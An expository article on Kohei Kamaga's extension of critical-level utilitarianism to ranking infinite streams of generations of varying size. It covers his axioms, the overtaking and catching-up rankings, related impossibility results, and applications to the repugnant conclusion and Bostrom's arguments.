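# Kohei Kamaga on evaluating infinitely many generations when population size varies

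## Ranking endless futures when population size can change

Kohei Kamaga is an economist at Sophia University in Tokyo. He works in welfare economics, which studies when one state of society is better than another. In 2016 he published an article in the journal *Social Choice and Welfare* on how to compare endless futures when the size of each generation can vary. The article extends critical-level utilitarianism, a rule for comparing finite populations of different sizes, to these futures.

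Economists describe such a future as a stream, which is an endless list of generations that records how well the people in each one live. Wellbeing, which economists usually call "utility", is a number for how well a person's whole life goes. Zero stands for a neutral life and positive numbers for lives worth living. A ranking is a relation of "at least as good as" between streams, and it has to be transitive: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It can leave some pairs of streams unranked.

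The usual model gives each generation a single number. Kamaga (2017), in *Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles*, points out that this leaves no room for inequality within a generation or for changes in its size. If the number is the average, a generation of two people at 5 and 5 looks the same as one with people at 1 and 9, and ten people at 5 look the same as ten thousand at 5. Using the total instead doesn't help much, since ten people at 5 and fifty people at 1 both come to 50. In some models of economic growth, population size responds to economic conditions, and a ranking of single-number streams cannot evaluate their outcomes.

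### Why adding up fails

A utilitarian can evaluate a finite history by adding up everyone's wellbeing, but for an endless history the sum usually has no finite value. If each generation has one person, the running total grows without limit whether everyone has wellbeing 1 or everyone has wellbeing 2. Comparing the totals therefore doesn't rank the two futures, even though every generation is better off with wellbeing 2.

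The standard solution is discounting. If each generation gets 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the first stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and the second is worth 20. But a person in the fiftieth generation then counts for about 0.6 per cent as much as a person in the first, purely because of when they live. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, quotes the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 called this practice "ethically indefensible".

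People who reject discounting want to keep two axioms. Under Strong Pareto, if two streams have equal population sizes, the first is better when someone has more wellbeing in it and nobody has less. Under Finite Anonymity, reordering finitely many generations does not change a stream's value, so (5, 1, 1, 1, …) is as good as (1, 5, 1, 1, …).

Together the two axioms settle some comparisons. For example, they rank (5, 1, 1, 1, …) above (1, 4, 1, 1, …), because swapping the first two generations of the second stream gives (4, 1, 1, 1, …), which is worse than the first stream by Strong Pareto. But they leave many pairs unranked. No finite number of swaps turns (1, 0, 1, 0, …) into (0, 1, 0, 1, …), or into a stream at least as good as that one for every generation, and the same holds in the other direction, so the two axioms alone don't rank these streams.

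### No complete ranking that anyone can write down

In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that there are complete rankings, ones that compare every pair of streams, that satisfy both axioms. He started with the comparisons that follow from the axioms and extended them to all remaining pairs, using a lemma whose proof needs the Axiom of Choice. This is the principle that one can pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, however many there are, even with no rule for picking. Svensson's proof therefore shows that such rankings exist but does not give a procedure for comparing two given streams. In 2003 Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that no such procedure exists.

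Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, confirmed this for streams whose entries can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. He showed that if a complete ranking satisfies Finite Anonymity and a weak form of Pareto, on which a stream is better if every generation is better off, then there is a non-measurable set, a set so irregular that no one can consistently assign it a size. Robert Solovay had already built a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable, and in which the axioms behind nearly all of classical analysis and formal economics still hold. The ranking does not exist in that model, so those axioms cannot be used to prove that it exists. They cannot be used to disprove it either. Zame also proved that adding the full Axiom of Choice does not produce a usable rule, because no ranking defined by a formula of set theory can be proved to satisfy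 both conditions.

Zame argued in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that any strict preference treating generations equally must fail to rank almost all pairs of streams. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to the paper gives a counterexample. They slightly change Svensson's argument to obtain a complete ranking that strictly ranks almost all pairs. Zame's results on constructibility still hold. Impartial rankings can therefore be decisive, but nobody can describe one that is.

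In a 2010 journal article, Lauwers reached a similar result by a different route. He used streams containing only zeros and ones, and a Pareto condition that applies when infinitely many generations gain. His construction starts from an infinite set of dates, such as 1, 4, 6, 9 and so on. One stream has ones from date 1 up to 4, from 6 up to 9, and so on. A second stream has ones in the blocks between. A complete ranking determines whether the second stream is better. If it is, dropping date 1 from the set makes the two streams trade places, except that one loses its first block of ones, so the second stream is no longer better. If it is not, dropping a suitable selection of dates makes it better. Every infinite set of dates therefore has an infinite subset with the opposite outcome. The sets for which the second stream is better form what mathematicians call a non-Ramsey collection, and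 the axioms that hold in Solovay's model are not enough to prove that such a collection exists.

A coarser scale of wellbeing can avoid these problems. If the only levels are 0 and 1, we can satisfy Zame's weak Pareto condition by ranking the stream of all ones at the top and tying all the others. That ranking is explicit but nearly useless. Dubey (2011), in *Fleurbaey–Michel conjecture on equitable weak Paretian social welfare order*, showed that a scale permits an explicit ranking under weak Pareto exactly when it contains no set of levels ordered like the positive and negative integers, with no lowest or highest member. Any continuous range of wellbeing contains such a set, so the scales that do permit an explicit ranking are of little use for comparing real lives.

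Anyone who wants a rule they can apply must then give up completeness, some sensitivity to wellbeing, or equal treatment of generations. Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024), in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, survey the field and trace its impossibility results mainly to the tension between Pareto and anonymity. Discounting gives up anonymity. Kamaga keeps both axioms and accepts incomplete rankings because the impossibility carries over to his model, which includes the one-number model as a special case with one person per generation. His rankings have complete extensions, but nobody can construct those either.

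### Critical levels for finite populations

Kamaga also needed a rule for comparing finite populations of different sizes. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson had introduced one in 1984, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, set out its foundations. The rule has a critical level, written α. Adding a person whose wellbeing is α, with everyone else unaffected, makes things neither better nor worse. Critical-level utilitarianism values a population with wellbeing levels u₁, …, uₙ at

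(u₁ − α) + (u₂ − α) + … + (uₙ − α).

If α = 2, ten people at wellbeing 5 are worth 10 × (5 − 2) = 30. Twenty people at 3 are worth 20, although their total wellbeing is higher, at 60 rather than 50. Adding a person at 1 lowers the value by 1, even though their life is worth living. Setting α = 0 gives classical utilitarianism, which ranks the twenty people higher. Blackorby and colleagues recommend a positive α to avoid the repugnant conclusion, in which a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller one of excellent lives.

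Critical-level generalized utilitarianism adds a function g, continuous and increasing, and values the population at

[g(u₁) − g(α)] + [g(u₂) − g(α)] + … + [g(uₙ) − g(α)].

If g is the identity, g(u) = u, this is the first formula again, and the ten people are still worth 30. Other choices of g build in a concern for inequality. Suppose g(u) = u up to 5, and each point above 5 counts for half. With α = 2, two people at 5 and 5 are worth 5 + 5 − 4 = 6, while two people at 1 and 9 are worth 1 + 7 − 4 = 4. With the identity, both pairs would be worth 6.

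The critical level α is the same for every population if two assumptions hold. The first is that adding the same people to two populations never changes how the two compare. The second is that for at least one population, A, adding a person at level α gives a population exactly as good as A alone. If we add any other population B to both sides of this comparison, A and B with the extra person are as good as A and B without. If we then remove A from both sides, B with the extra person is as good as B alone, so α is a critical level for B as well.

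Average utilitarianism violates the independence assumption. Its critical level is the current average, so adding a person with well-being 5 makes a population worse if its average is 8 and better if its average is 3. Whether it is good to add someone depends on the well-being of everyone else, including people who died long ago.

A constant α also allows populations of different sizes to be compared as if they were the same size. Adding ten people at level 2 to the ten people at 5 does not change the population's value, and it leaves twenty people on each side, with totals of 70 and 60. The difference of 10 is the same as between 30 and 20 above. Blackorby and colleagues use this method to prove that the critical-level generalized rules are the only complete, anonymous rankings of finite populations that satisfy continuity, Strong Pareto, the independence assumption, and the existence of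 a critical level for at least one population.

*Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), by the same three economists, extends the analysis to people with different birth dates and lengths of life. They use a condition called independence of the utilities of the dead, arrive at the same family of rules, and find that their framework excludes social discounting. Excluding discounting fits well with Finite Anonymity, but it means the critical-level sum can diverge over endless time, just as an ordinary sum can.

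### Kamaga's framework

Kamaga first worked with the one-number model. In articles from 2009, 2010 and 2014, listed in EconPapers' *Details about Kohei Kamaga*, he studied stronger forms of anonymity for streams in that model. The 2016 article allowed population size to vary, and the 2017 manuscript combines the same framework with leximin, a rule that gives absolute priority to the worst-off. Kamaga (2020), in *Social Welfare Evaluation and Intergenerational Equity*, devotes a chapter to variable population size. Later work with Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber, beginning with Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria*, imposes Strong Anonymity, under which even reordering infinitely many people leaves a stream's value unchanged. With Walter Bossert and Susumu Cato, he has studied how critical levels relate to sufficiency thresholds, below which people have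 a special claim to priority. Sophia University's *Curriculum Vitaes* includes abstracts of several of these papers.

In the 2016 framework, a generation is a list of wellbeing levels, one for each person in it. The list can have any finite length. A stream is an endless sequence of these lists, such as (5, 5), (3), (4, 4, 4), and so on. The first T generations are the stream's head, and the rest are its tail. Every generation must contain at least one person, so the model excludes histories that end in extinction.

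Besides transitivity, Kamaga places two conditions on a ranking. The first is that it must not matter which person in a generation has which level of well-being, so a generation with people at 1 and 9 is as good as one with people at 9 and 1. Levels can be rearranged in every generation at once, which can affect infinitely many people, but nobody moves from one generation to another.

His second condition is completeness for streams with a common tail. If two streams are identical from some date on, the ranking must compare them. Suppose one future starts with ten people at 5 and another with twenty people at 3, and in both every later generation consists of one person at 4. Critical-level utilitarianism with α = 2 would rank the first higher, by 30 to 20. A stream with one person at 5 in every generation never coincides with a stream with two people at 4 in every generation, so a ranking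 may leave these two unranked. Kamaga's three rankings differ in how they treat pairs of this sort.

The two earlier axioms need slight changes. Strong Pareto applies only when each generation has the same number of people in both streams. Finite Anonymity now applies to swaps of whole generations, so a generation of two people can trade places with a generation of three million.

Everything above concerns lists of numbers, but people choose between policies and the histories that follow from them. Kamaga's welfarism theorem connects the two. Blackorby and colleagues' finite version starts with a method that ranks complete social alternatives for every possible assignment of wellbeing to people. The method must satisfy three conditions: two alternatives are equally good if the same people live in both and each person is equally well off in both, the comparison of two alternatives depends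 only on information about those two, and people's names do not matter. Any such method amounts to a single anonymous ranking of lists of wellbeing, so one alternative is at least as good as another exactly when its list ranks at least as high.

Kamaga's theorem, the first main result of the 2016 article, does the same for endless futures, using anonymity within each generation. The ranking of social alternatives depends only on a ranking of streams that meets the two conditions above. Kamaga can therefore leave laws, technologies and identities out of the analysis and work with streams alone. If one policy protects a coastline and another moves its inhabitants inland, and both lead to the same wellbeing levels in every generation, the two policies are equally good, even if they cause different people to be born. Someone who thinks that rights or the natural world matter apart from anyone's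 wellbeing will reject the theorem's assumptions, and its proof gives no reason to accept them.

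## Kamaga's three critical-level rankings and their axioms

The 2016 article defines three rankings of streams, all built on the critical-level sum. For a stream u, let V_T(u) be the sum of g(wellbeing) − g(α) over everyone in the first T generations. Those generations contain finitely many people, so the sum is finite, and we can use it to compare the first T generations of two streams even when their population sizes differ. The rankings differ in how they treat the generations after T.

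The most cautious is the tail-dominance ranking, which Kamaga calls the critical-level generalized utilitarian social welfare relation. Under it, u is at least as good as v if two conditions hold for some date T:

- V_T(u) ≥ V_T(v).
- In every generation after T, u and v have equally many people, and we can pair them off so that nobody in u has less wellbeing than their partner in v.

Economists call the pairing condition the Suppes–Sen grading principle. Suppose g is the identity and α = 2. One future begins with ten people at 5 and another with twenty at 3, so their critical-level totals at the start are 30 and 20. Every later generation has two people, at 6 and 2 in the first future and at 6 and 1 in the second. Pairing 6 with 6 and 2 with 1 shows that the first future has the better tail, so it ranks higher overall. If the later generations of the second future are at 5 and 3 instead,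 no pairing makes everyone in one future's tail at least as well off as their counterpart in the other. The two futures are then unranked, even though 6 and 2 have the same total as 5 and 3.

The overtaking and catching-up rankings drop the pairing condition and compare the sums again at every later date. They adapt criteria for one-number streams that the economists Atsumi and von Weizsäcker published in 1965. Under overtaking,

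- u is better than v if, from some date on, V_T(u) > V_T(v) at every T;
- u and v are equally good if, from some date on, V_T(u) = V_T(v) at every T.

Under catching-up, u is at least as good as v exactly when, from some date on, V_T(u) ≥ V_T(v) at every T. It is better if also V_T(u) > V_T(v) at infinitely many T.

Both of these rank the pair that tail dominance left open. Each later generation adds 4 to both sums, so the first future stays 10 ahead. With one person per generation, all three rankings also place (0, 3, 3, 3, …) above (4, 2, 2, 2, …), even though its sum is lower at first. The two sums are equal at the fifth generation, and the sum for (0, 3, 3, 3, …) is higher from the sixth onward.

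### Two worked comparisons

Suppose every generation has ten people at utility level 5 in one stream and twenty people at level 4 in another. If g is the identity function, the sums after T generations are 10T(5 − α) and 20T(4 − α), so the second exceeds the first by T(30 − 10α). If α is below 3, the second sum is larger for every T, and both overtaking and catching-up rank the larger population higher. If α is above 3, they rank the smaller population higher. If α is exactly 3, the streams are equally good.

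The tail-dominance ranking does not compare these streams at any value of α, because the generations never match in size. It would not compare them even if each generation in the second stream had the same ten people at 5 plus an eleventh at 100. Only the other two rankings can be useful when population sizes differ forever.

Overtaking and catching-up differ on the streams (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), with one person per generation. The critical level cancels out, and the first stream's cumulative lead is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Catching-up ranks the first stream higher because it never falls behind and is ahead at every odd date. Overtaking leaves the pair unranked because it requires one stream to stay ahead, or the two to stay tied, from some date on.

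Exchanging generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, in both streams turns the first into (0, 1, 0, 1, …) and the second into (1, 0, 1, 0, …). Catching-up now ranks the second higher, although nobody's wellbeing has changed. Finite Anonymity doesn't rule this out, because the reordering moves infinitely many generations.

Overtaking has the same weakness. Asheim and colleagues reorder both streams to read (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …). The first stream's running total is then higher at every date, by a margin that grows without limit, so overtaking ranks it higher. Another reordering gives the second stream the same growing lead.

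### The axioms and what they establish

Five axioms characterize the tail-dominance ranking, including Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity. Another, Weak Existence of Critical Levels, requires only that at least one stream has a critical level in at least one generation. Existence Independence requires that adding the same people to two streams with a common tail does not change how the streams rank, even if people are added to every generation.

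The fifth axiom is Restricted Continuity. Given the other four, it amounts to the continuity condition from the finite theory, applied to heads: if one head is better than another, small enough changes in people's wellbeing leave it better. Applied to whole streams, continuity is a far stronger demand. *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* (2025) cites Peter Diamond's 1965 proof that no continuous complete ranking can satisfy a standard Pareto condition and be impartial between any two generations. (Asheim and colleagues use the name Restricted Continuity for a different axiom, about combining a stream with endlessly many people at one level.)

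Kamaga proves that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if, for some α and some g, the tail-dominance ranking is a subrelation of it. Such a ranking keeps every strict preference and every indifference of tail dominance, and may add other comparisons. A characterization "in terms of subrelation" thus describes a family of rankings by its smallest member. The finite theorem is stronger in this respect, because only the critical-level generalized rules themselves satisfy its axioms.

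The example of the ten people at 5 and the twenty at 4 shows how much the five axioms leave open. With α = 2, tail dominance does not rank the pair, so we can add either verdict to it, along with whatever follows by transitivity, and still satisfy all five axioms. One of the resulting rankings puts the smaller population higher, even though the larger one's lead grows by 10 with every generation.

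Further axioms are needed to exclude such a ranking. Suppose everything after generation T in streams u and v is replaced with the same tail. Weak Preference Consistency requires that u be better than v if the modified u is strictly better than the modified v for every T and every shared tail. Indifference Consistency requires that u and v be equally good if the modified streams are equally good for every T and every shared tail. Strong Preference Consistency requires that u be better than v even if the modified u is only at least as good for every T and strictly better for infinitely many T.

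Again in terms of subrelation, a ranking satisfies the five axioms plus Weak Preference Consistency and Indifference Consistency exactly when it contains overtaking as a subrelation. Replacing Weak Preference Consistency with Strong Preference Consistency gives the corresponding result for catching-up. In the alternating example, the streams cut off at date 1 are 1 and 0, so the first is better. Cut off at date 2, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equally good by Finite Anonymity. This pattern repeats, so the strong axiom applies and the weak one does not.

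The consistency axioms are the most open to dispute. They treat an infinite stream as the limit of its initial segments, taken in order of time, so the order matters. Someone who finds it absurd that reordering both futures could reverse their ranking has a reason to reject even the weak axiom, because it applies in both directions to Asheim and colleagues' reordered streams. But rejecting it may leave the ten people at 5 and the twenty at 4 unranked.

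### How the proof works

The theorems above come from the 2016 article. In the 2017 manuscript, Kamaga gives a more general argument and uses it to characterize rankings based on leximin, which puts the worst-off first. Combined with the finite theorem for the critical-level sum, the same argument also yields the 2016 results. The main idea is to reduce a comparison of streams to a comparison of two finite lists. The argument begins by showing that individuals, not just whole generations, can trade places across time.

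Suppose the first two generations of a stream are (5, 9) and (3), and we want to exchange the 5 and the 3. Finite Anonymity makes the stream as good as one that begins (3), (5, 9). Existence Independence lets us add a person at 5 to the first generation and a person at 3 to the second on both sides, together with one identical person in each later generation. This gives

(5, 9, 5), (3, 3) and (3, 5), (5, 9, 3),

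which are still equally good. Exchanging the two generations on the right turns it into (5, 9, 3), (3, 5). If we now take the added people away from both sides, (5, 9), (3) remains on the left and (9, 3), (5) on the right. The 5 and the 3 have traded places.

Weak Existence of Critical Levels guarantees a critical level α for one stream at one date. As in the argument for finite populations, adding a second population to both sides and then removing the first shows that α is a critical level for every stream at that date. Finite Anonymity extends this to all other dates.

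Now take two streams with a common tail from generation 3 on. One begins (5, 9), (3) and the other begins (4), (6). Adding people at α changes neither stream's value, so we can pad the first to (5, 9, α), (3, α, α) and the second to (4, α), (6, α, α). Then we move people between generations until everyone who isn't at α is in generation 1:

(5, 9, 3), (α, α, α) and (4, 6), (α, α, α).

The streams now differ only in their first generation. By Existence Independence, the later generations they share do not affect the comparison, so the ranking depends only on how (5, 9, 3) compares with (4, 6). The axioms on streams ensure that the ranking of such lists meets all the conditions of Blackorby and colleagues' finite theorem, so it must be a critical-level generalized rule. With α = 2 and g the identity, the first list has a value of 11 and the second a value of 6, so the first is better.

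The remaining case is streams whose tails differ. For tail dominance, suppose u has a better head than v, and each person in u's later generations is at least as well off as their partner in v. Let w be the stream with u's head and v's tail. By Strong Pareto, u is at least as good as w. And w is better than v, because it has the better head and the same tail. By transitivity, u is better than v.

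Weak Preference Consistency cannot be applied directly to overtaking, because it requires u's head to be better at every date, and an overtaking stream may lead only from some later date. Kamaga therefore moves everyone in the early generations into the first one and fills the gaps with people at α. In the earlier example, (0, 3, 3, 3, …) led (4, 2, 2, 2, …) only from the sixth generation. If we move the first six people in each stream into generation 1, the first stream leads there by 15 to 14 in total wellbeing and stays ahead.

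### Putting the worst-off first

Because the argument is general, Kamaga can replace the sum with another finite rule, leximin, which compares the worst-off person in each population, then the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. For populations of different sizes, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proposed in 1996 adding people at the critical level to the smaller one until the sizes match, and then comparing. The 2017 manuscript extends this critical-level leximin rule to infinite streams in three versions, which use tail dominance, overtaking and catching-up.

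In one population, each generation has ten people at welfare level 5, and in another, each has twenty at level 4. To compare them, we add ten people at the critical level α to each generation of the smaller population. If α = 3.5, the worst-off people in the smaller population are then at 3.5, while everyone in the larger one is at 4, so leximin overtaking ranks the larger population higher. The critical-level sum, however, ranks the smaller population higher, by 15 to 10 per generation. Leximin overtaking ranks the smaller population higher only when α is at least 4.

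The only difference in the axioms is that Hammond Equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond, replaces Restricted Continuity. It requires that, for at least one generation, the new stream is at least as good as the old if a worse-off person in that generation gains, a better-off person loses, the first does not end up above the second, and nothing else changes. A change from (1, 9) to (2, 3) qualifies, although the better-off person loses six points and the worse-off person gains one.

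No ranking can satisfy both Hammond Equity and Restricted Continuity along with the other four axioms. Restricted Continuity and the other four require a sum with a continuous g, and in such a sum a tiny gain at the bottom cannot make up for every loss higher up. Leximin is not continuous. It ranks (2.001, 3) above (2, 9), and would do so for any smaller gain at the bottom, but with no gain it ranks (2, 9) above (2, 3). Anyone who accepts the other four axioms therefore has to decide whether a large enough loss to the better-off can outweigh a small gain to the worst-off.

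### Rules that the method does not cover

Kamaga points out in the manuscript's conclusion that his method has a limit. His proofs that the extended rankings are well defined use Existence Independence, which several established rules for finite populations violate. These include average utilitarianism and rank-discounted utilitarianism. The latter weights each person by how many others are worse off, so adding the same people to two populations can change everyone's rank.

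An overtaking ranking based on averages can fail to compare two streams that differ only in their first generation, although Kamaga requires every ranking to compare such pairs. Suppose one stream begins with one person at 5 and another with two people at 4 each, and both continue with one person per generation, at 0, 6, 0, 6 and so on. The averages are 5 and 4 after one generation, 2.5 and about 2.67 after two, and about 3.67 and 3.5 after three. The lead keeps changing forever, so the ranking cannot compare the two streams.

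Existence Independence is sufficient for Kamaga's construction, but he does not prove that the excluded rules have no reasonable extension to endless streams. He suggests that rules that don't satisfy this axiom may need a different construction, which he leaves to future research.

### Can a finite act make a difference?

The requirement to compare all streams with a common tail also bears on a well-known problem in philosophy, which Bostrom (2011) calls "infinitarian paralysis". *Infinite Ethics* considers a world with infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad things, each above some minimum size. Cosmology suggests that ours may be such a world. If the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, this world contains infinite positive value and infinite negative value. People can add or remove only a finite amount, which changes neither infinity, so causing a famine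 and ending world hunger seem to be ethically equivalent.

Kamaga does not discuss Bostrom's problem, so applying his framework to it is an inference. The answer is straightforward when an act affects finitely many generations, because the futures with and without the act have a common tail and all three rankings compare them by their heads alone. If a famine lowers ten people from 5 to 1 and changes nothing else, the future with the famine is worse, by 40 if g is the identity. The rankings never use the total for each future, so it does not matter that these totals are infinite or undefined.

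Philosophers had already proposed rules of this sort. Bostrom discusses one by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, which ranks one world above another if it is better over every large enough finite set of locations, such as people or days. Their rule requires both worlds to have the same locations, so if the locations are people, it cannot compare two futures in which different numbers of people exist, whereas the critical-level sum can. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, find that under many extensions of total utilitarianism to infinite worlds, if we can affect only a finite part of the universe, we can reason as if only that part existed.

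It is less clear how often real acts meet the condition. A common tail requires exactly the same wellbeing levels in each generation from some date on, though the people can differ. An act with small effects that never quite die out gives no common tail, and all three rankings, including tail dominance, may then fail to rank the alternatives. For instance, the lead alternates for ever between the streams (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …), so even catching-up leaves them unranked. Tarsney and Wilkinson likewise regard the improbable cases in which our acts have infinite predictable effects as a substantial unresolved problem.

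Bostrom's world, unlike Kamaga's model, may also contain infinitely many people at the same time, spread over infinitely many planets. Each of Kamaga's generations is finite. One could list planets instead of generations, but planets have no natural order, and the order chosen could determine the verdict on acts with infinitely many effects. It would not matter for acts with finitely many effects. Kamaga's model also has no probabilities, while Bostrom's argument requires only a non-zero chance that the world is infinite.

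Bostrom adds that a solution should avoid "fanaticism", the implausible results that can follow from giving infinite goods absolute priority over finite ones. Kamaga's rankings give infinite goods this priority when a gain of fixed size lasts for ever. Suppose there is one person per generation, everyone starts at the same level, and g is the identity. If the first person gives up 1,000 points of wellbeing so that each later person gains 0.01, the total gain equals the loss after 100,000 later generations and exceeds it from then on. The sacrifice is therefore better under all three rankings, and would still be better if the loss were a million times larger.

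## What a positive critical level implies for large populations

Kamaga's axioms guarantee that a critical level exists but leave its value open. Whether ten people at 5 are better than twenty at 4 depends on that value. To narrow the choice, Kamaga uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion.

### Avoiding the repugnant conclusion

The 2016 article restates Parfit's repugnant conclusion for infinite streams of generations. Each generation is assigned a population size and two positive levels of wellbeing, one higher than the other. A ranking implies the conclusion if, for every such assignment, some stream with more people in every generation, all at the lower level, is better than the stream with the original numbers at the higher level. Overtaking with α = 0 and g the identity has this implication. For example, ten people at 10 add 100 to total wellbeing in each generation,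 while 1,001 people at 0.1 add 100.1.

Kamaga's axiom, Avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion, requires that for at least one choice of population sizes and well-being levels, the smaller and better-off stream is at least as good as every larger stream at the lower level.

Overtaking and catching-up satisfy the axiom exactly when α is positive. Suppose α = 2, and compare ten people at wellbeing level 2 in every generation with any larger number at level 1. The ten people add nothing to the critical-level sum, while each person at level 1 lowers it, so the smaller population is ahead at every date. The same argument works for any positive α if the better-off people are at α and the others are between 0 and α. If α is zero or negative, every person with positive wellbeing adds to the sum. Enough people at any positive level in each generation will then outweigh a smaller population at any higher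 level, so the axiom fails. Kamaga proves the corresponding result for the leximin versions.

The tail-dominance ranking never compares streams whose generations always differ in size, so it does not imply the repugnant conclusion at any α, even zero. But it fails the axiom, which requires the smaller population to be at least as good as the larger one, not merely unranked against it.

The axiom requires only one exception, so even a critical level of 0.001 satisfies it, because no number of people at 0.0005 can then beat ten people at 10. Yet 100,000 people at 0.002 do beat them, by 100 to 99.99 per generation, and few readers of Parfit would find that less repugnant. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, show a related problem in the wider literature, where many rankings reputed to escape the conclusion do not escape it in every instance, because the formal definitions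 exclude some repugnant cases. Kamaga's definition is also narrow in that it covers only streams in which everyone in a generation has the same wellbeing.

Another way to avoid the repugnant conclusion, besides setting a positive critical level, is to require impartiality among infinitely many people, as Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020) do in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*.

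### What it costs

A positive critical level has three well-known drawbacks, and the 2016 article formulates each for endless futures. In the examples below, g is the identity, α = 2, and all generations within a stream are the same, so overtaking and catching-up both rank the stream with the larger critical-level sum per generation higher.

The weak repugnant conclusion, which Kamaga credits to the philosopher John Broome, is the repugnant conclusion restricted to lives above the critical level. With a critical level of 2, ten people at 10 are worth 80 and 801 people at 2.1 are worth 80.1, so the larger population is better. How troubling this is depends on how good a life at 2 is. If it is fairly good, a vast population slightly above that level may be no cause for alarm.

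According to Parfit's mere addition principle, adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse. A positive critical level violates this principle. In the earlier example with α = 2, adding a person with well-being 1 made the outcome worse, and adding one such person to every generation makes an endless future worse too.

The last drawback is the very sadistic conclusion, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. A ranking implies it if, for every stream in which everyone has negative wellbeing, there is a worse stream in which everyone has positive wellbeing. With a critical level of 2, a stream with one person at −10 in every generation is worth −12 per generation. A stream with thirteen people at 1 in every generation is worth −13 per generation, so it is worse. However miserable a generation is, its sum is finite, so a generation with enough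 people at 1 has a lower sum.

Changing the critical level eases one of these problems but worsens the other. At α = 6, the weak repugnant conclusion concerns people just above 6, which is easier to accept. But adding someone at 5 now makes things worse, and as few as four people at 1 (a total of −20) are worse than one person at −10 (a total of −16). Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, point out that no critical level lets critical-level generalized utilitarianism avoid both the repugnant and the very sadistic conclusions. Their proposal, a rank-discounted version of the rule, avoids both, but Kamaga's method does not cover it.

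The dilemma also arises for variable-value principles, on which the value of extra people depends on how many there already are. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga found that, under a mild condition on the limit, any such principle that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic conclusion, a relative of Arrhenius's very sadistic conclusion. The sadistic conclusion is that adding people with negative wellbeing can be better than adding people with positive wellbeing.

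Leximin does better on this last point. To compare one person at −10 with thirteen at 1, we add twelve people at 2 to the smaller population. Its worst-off member is still at −10, while everyone in the larger population is at 1, so the population of thirteen is better. Kamaga proves that, under leximin overtaking, streams of positive lives are always better than streams of negative lives if and only if α is zero or higher.

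Leximin does no better on the other two problems. Adding someone at 1 still makes things worse, because we compare that person with a person at 2 on the other side. The weak repugnant conclusion becomes much easier to reach. To compare ten people at 10 with eleven at 2.1, we add one person at 2 to the smaller population. That person is worse off than anyone in the larger population, so the larger one is better. The critical-level sum needed 801 people for this, while leximin needs only one more than ten. But if the eleven people are at 1.9 instead, the ten are better, and adding more people at 1.9 can't change that. Someone drawn to leximin by its treatment of miserable lives has to accept this abrupt change at the critical level.

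### The cost of delay

Nick Bostrom's 2003 article "Astronomical Waste" estimated how many lives are lost by delaying humanity's expansion into space. Kamaga's *Axiomatic analysis of intergenerational equity with variable population size and sustainability* mentions pensions, migration and climate policy as areas where his results matter, but not space expansion. Applying his rankings to Bostrom's argument is therefore an inference.

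Suppose that without delay every generation has 100 people at well-being level 5. With delay, the first three generations have only ten people each, also at level 5, and all later ones have 100. The two futures are the same from the fourth generation on, so all three of Kamaga's rankings can compare them. Delay removes 270 people. If the critical level α is 2, each would have added 3 to the sum, so delay lowers the sum by 810. If α is 6, each would have subtracted 1, so delay raises it by 270. If α is 5, delay makes no difference.

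Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, observe that additive views, among which they include critical-level views, generally give great importance to large changes in population size. The effect is also large in the example, but its direction depends on α. An advocate of rapid expansion who accepts critical-level utilitarianism has to show that the additional people would live above the critical level, not just that their lives would be worth living. If they would live below it, larger numbers strengthen the case for waiting.

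A permanent loss matters more than any temporary delay. Keep α = 2, and suppose that a hasty expansion avoids the delay but leaves 99 people in every generation instead of 100. After three generations the hasty future is ahead by 801. Its lead then shrinks by 3 per generation, so the two futures are level at the 270th generation and the patient one leads from the 271st. Overtaking and catching-up both rank the patient future higher, while tail dominance does not rank the two.

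This resembles Bostrom's conclusion that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. But Kamaga's framework cannot express that conclusion, because it excludes extinction and has no probabilities. A generation of one person at exactly α could stand in for an empty one, since both would add zero to the sum, but this is a further assumption that none of Kamaga's theorems support.

A policy that reduces risk changes the chances of several futures, and a natural way to compare such policies would be by their expected sums at each date. If haste brought a 1 per cent chance of having ten people in every generation after the third, the expected loss would be 2.7 per generation. After 300 further generations, the total expected loss would exceed the 810 gained from avoiding the delay. Kamaga's theorems do not address whether axioms like his support such a rule.

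### Choosing when to stop

Nakano and Nishimura (2024), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, allow a future to end. In their model, a planner chooses how many equal-sized generations will exist and maximizes the sum of each one's wellbeing minus α, so a generation that never exists counts for zero.

In their simplest case there is no discounting, and the dynasty lives off a stock of 150 units that does not grow. Wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption and reaches the critical level when a generation consumes one unit. If n generations share the stock equally, each consumes 150/n, and the total value is

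n × log(150/n).

This is largest when n is 150/e, or about 55, and each generation then consumes about 2.7 units. Beyond that, up to 150 generations could share equally without falling below the critical level, but each added generation would reduce the others' well-being by more than it contributed. With more than 150 generations, equal shares would put everyone below the critical level.

When capital is productive, the best dynasty may never end, and whether it ends can depend on a very small change in the technology. One parameter measures how strongly output responds to capital. With no discounting and the other settings fixed, lowering this parameter from 0.992 to 0.991 changes the best dynasty from an endless one to one that stops after 117 further generations.

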